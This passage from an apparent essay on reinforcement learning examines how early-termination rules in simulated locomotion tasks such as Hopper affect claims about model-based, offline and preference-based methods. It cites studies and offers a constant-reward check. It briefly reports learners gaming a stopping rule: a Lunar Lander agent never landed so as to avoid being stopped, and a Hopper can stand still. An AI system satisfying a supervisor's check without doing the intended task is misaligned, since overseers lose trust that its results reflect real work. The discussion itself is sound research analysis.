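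If the task keeps the standard ending rule, a programmer can code it into the planner, which can then check every imagined state, including states the robot has never visited. An ordinary learner gets only one piece of information about the rule per step and has to fall to find out where the limits are. If the model-based method learns from fewer steps, part of its advantage may come from having the rule in advance.

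The alternative is to learn the rule from data. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), which estimates how well a policy would do without running it, adds a model output that predicts the probability that the episode ends at each step. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for two of the methods it compares, but only on tasks with termination conditions, following the code of TD-MPC2, a widely used planner that handles tasks with and without termination.

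Small errors in this prediction can greatly change the estimated value. A Hopper that earns 3 per step and never falls has a value of 300 at γ = 0.99. If the model wrongly predicts an ending on 1% of healthy steps, the estimate drops to 3 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 151. If the model misses real falls, the planner overrates movements that risk a fall.

Some model-based methods depend on termination more than others. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) trained several algorithms on Hopper with and without the ending rule, using 30 seeds. MBPO, which trains its policy on trajectories generated by a learned model, performed poorly without the rule. ALM, another model-based method, and SAC, which has no model, each achieved similar returns with and without it.

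If the 2024 experiment kept a bonus that depends on being healthy, its reward still included the same bounds, which may be why SAC could do without the ending rule. Sun and colleagues had removed the alive bonus in the experiment where TD3 failed, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

### Is a fall rule a legitimate part of the task?

All this is arguably harmless. A fall can break a real robot, so its designer has good reason to end the attempt and let the learner know. A tilt sensor can detect the fall, and designers don't expect a robot to learn from its speed alone that it should avoid falling. Peng and colleagues describe early termination as another way of shaping the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) goes further and treats termination as an efficient way for people to express preferences that are hard to write as a reward.

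The reply is right about building robots, except that real robots often can't rely on easy resets, as Qiu and colleagues point out. A real robot can detect that it has fallen, but someone has to pick it up, whereas a simulator puts its robot back on its feet automatically, thousands of times. Training data from the simulator therefore include far more fresh starts than a real robot would get.

An ending rule also gives only partial information. In the Lunar Lander experiments of Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground and never landed. Similarly, a Hopper can avoid termination by standing still for 1,000 steps. The bounds rule out falling, but the learner needs another signal to make the robot move.

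Whether the ending rule causes a problem therefore depends on what a researcher claims. It doesn't affect the claim that a controller walks well, or that one algorithm beats another when both get the same reward and ending rule. It also doesn't affect results on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, or Christiano and colleagues' preference-learning results on robots, because none of these used termination.

If falls ended the episodes during training, the ending rule weakens the claim that a method inferred upright walking from preferences, demonstrations or curiosity. The rule also weakens claims that an offline algorithm succeeded by maximising its reward, or that upright walking emerges from a reward for speed alone.

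A researcher can check how much the ending rule contributes by retraining the same method with a constant reward of 1. On Hopper, standing still for a full episode scores about 1,000, so a method that scores 1,200 may have learned little beyond staying up, while one that scores 3,000 must have learned to move. This check matters more on Humanoid, where standing still scores about 5,000.
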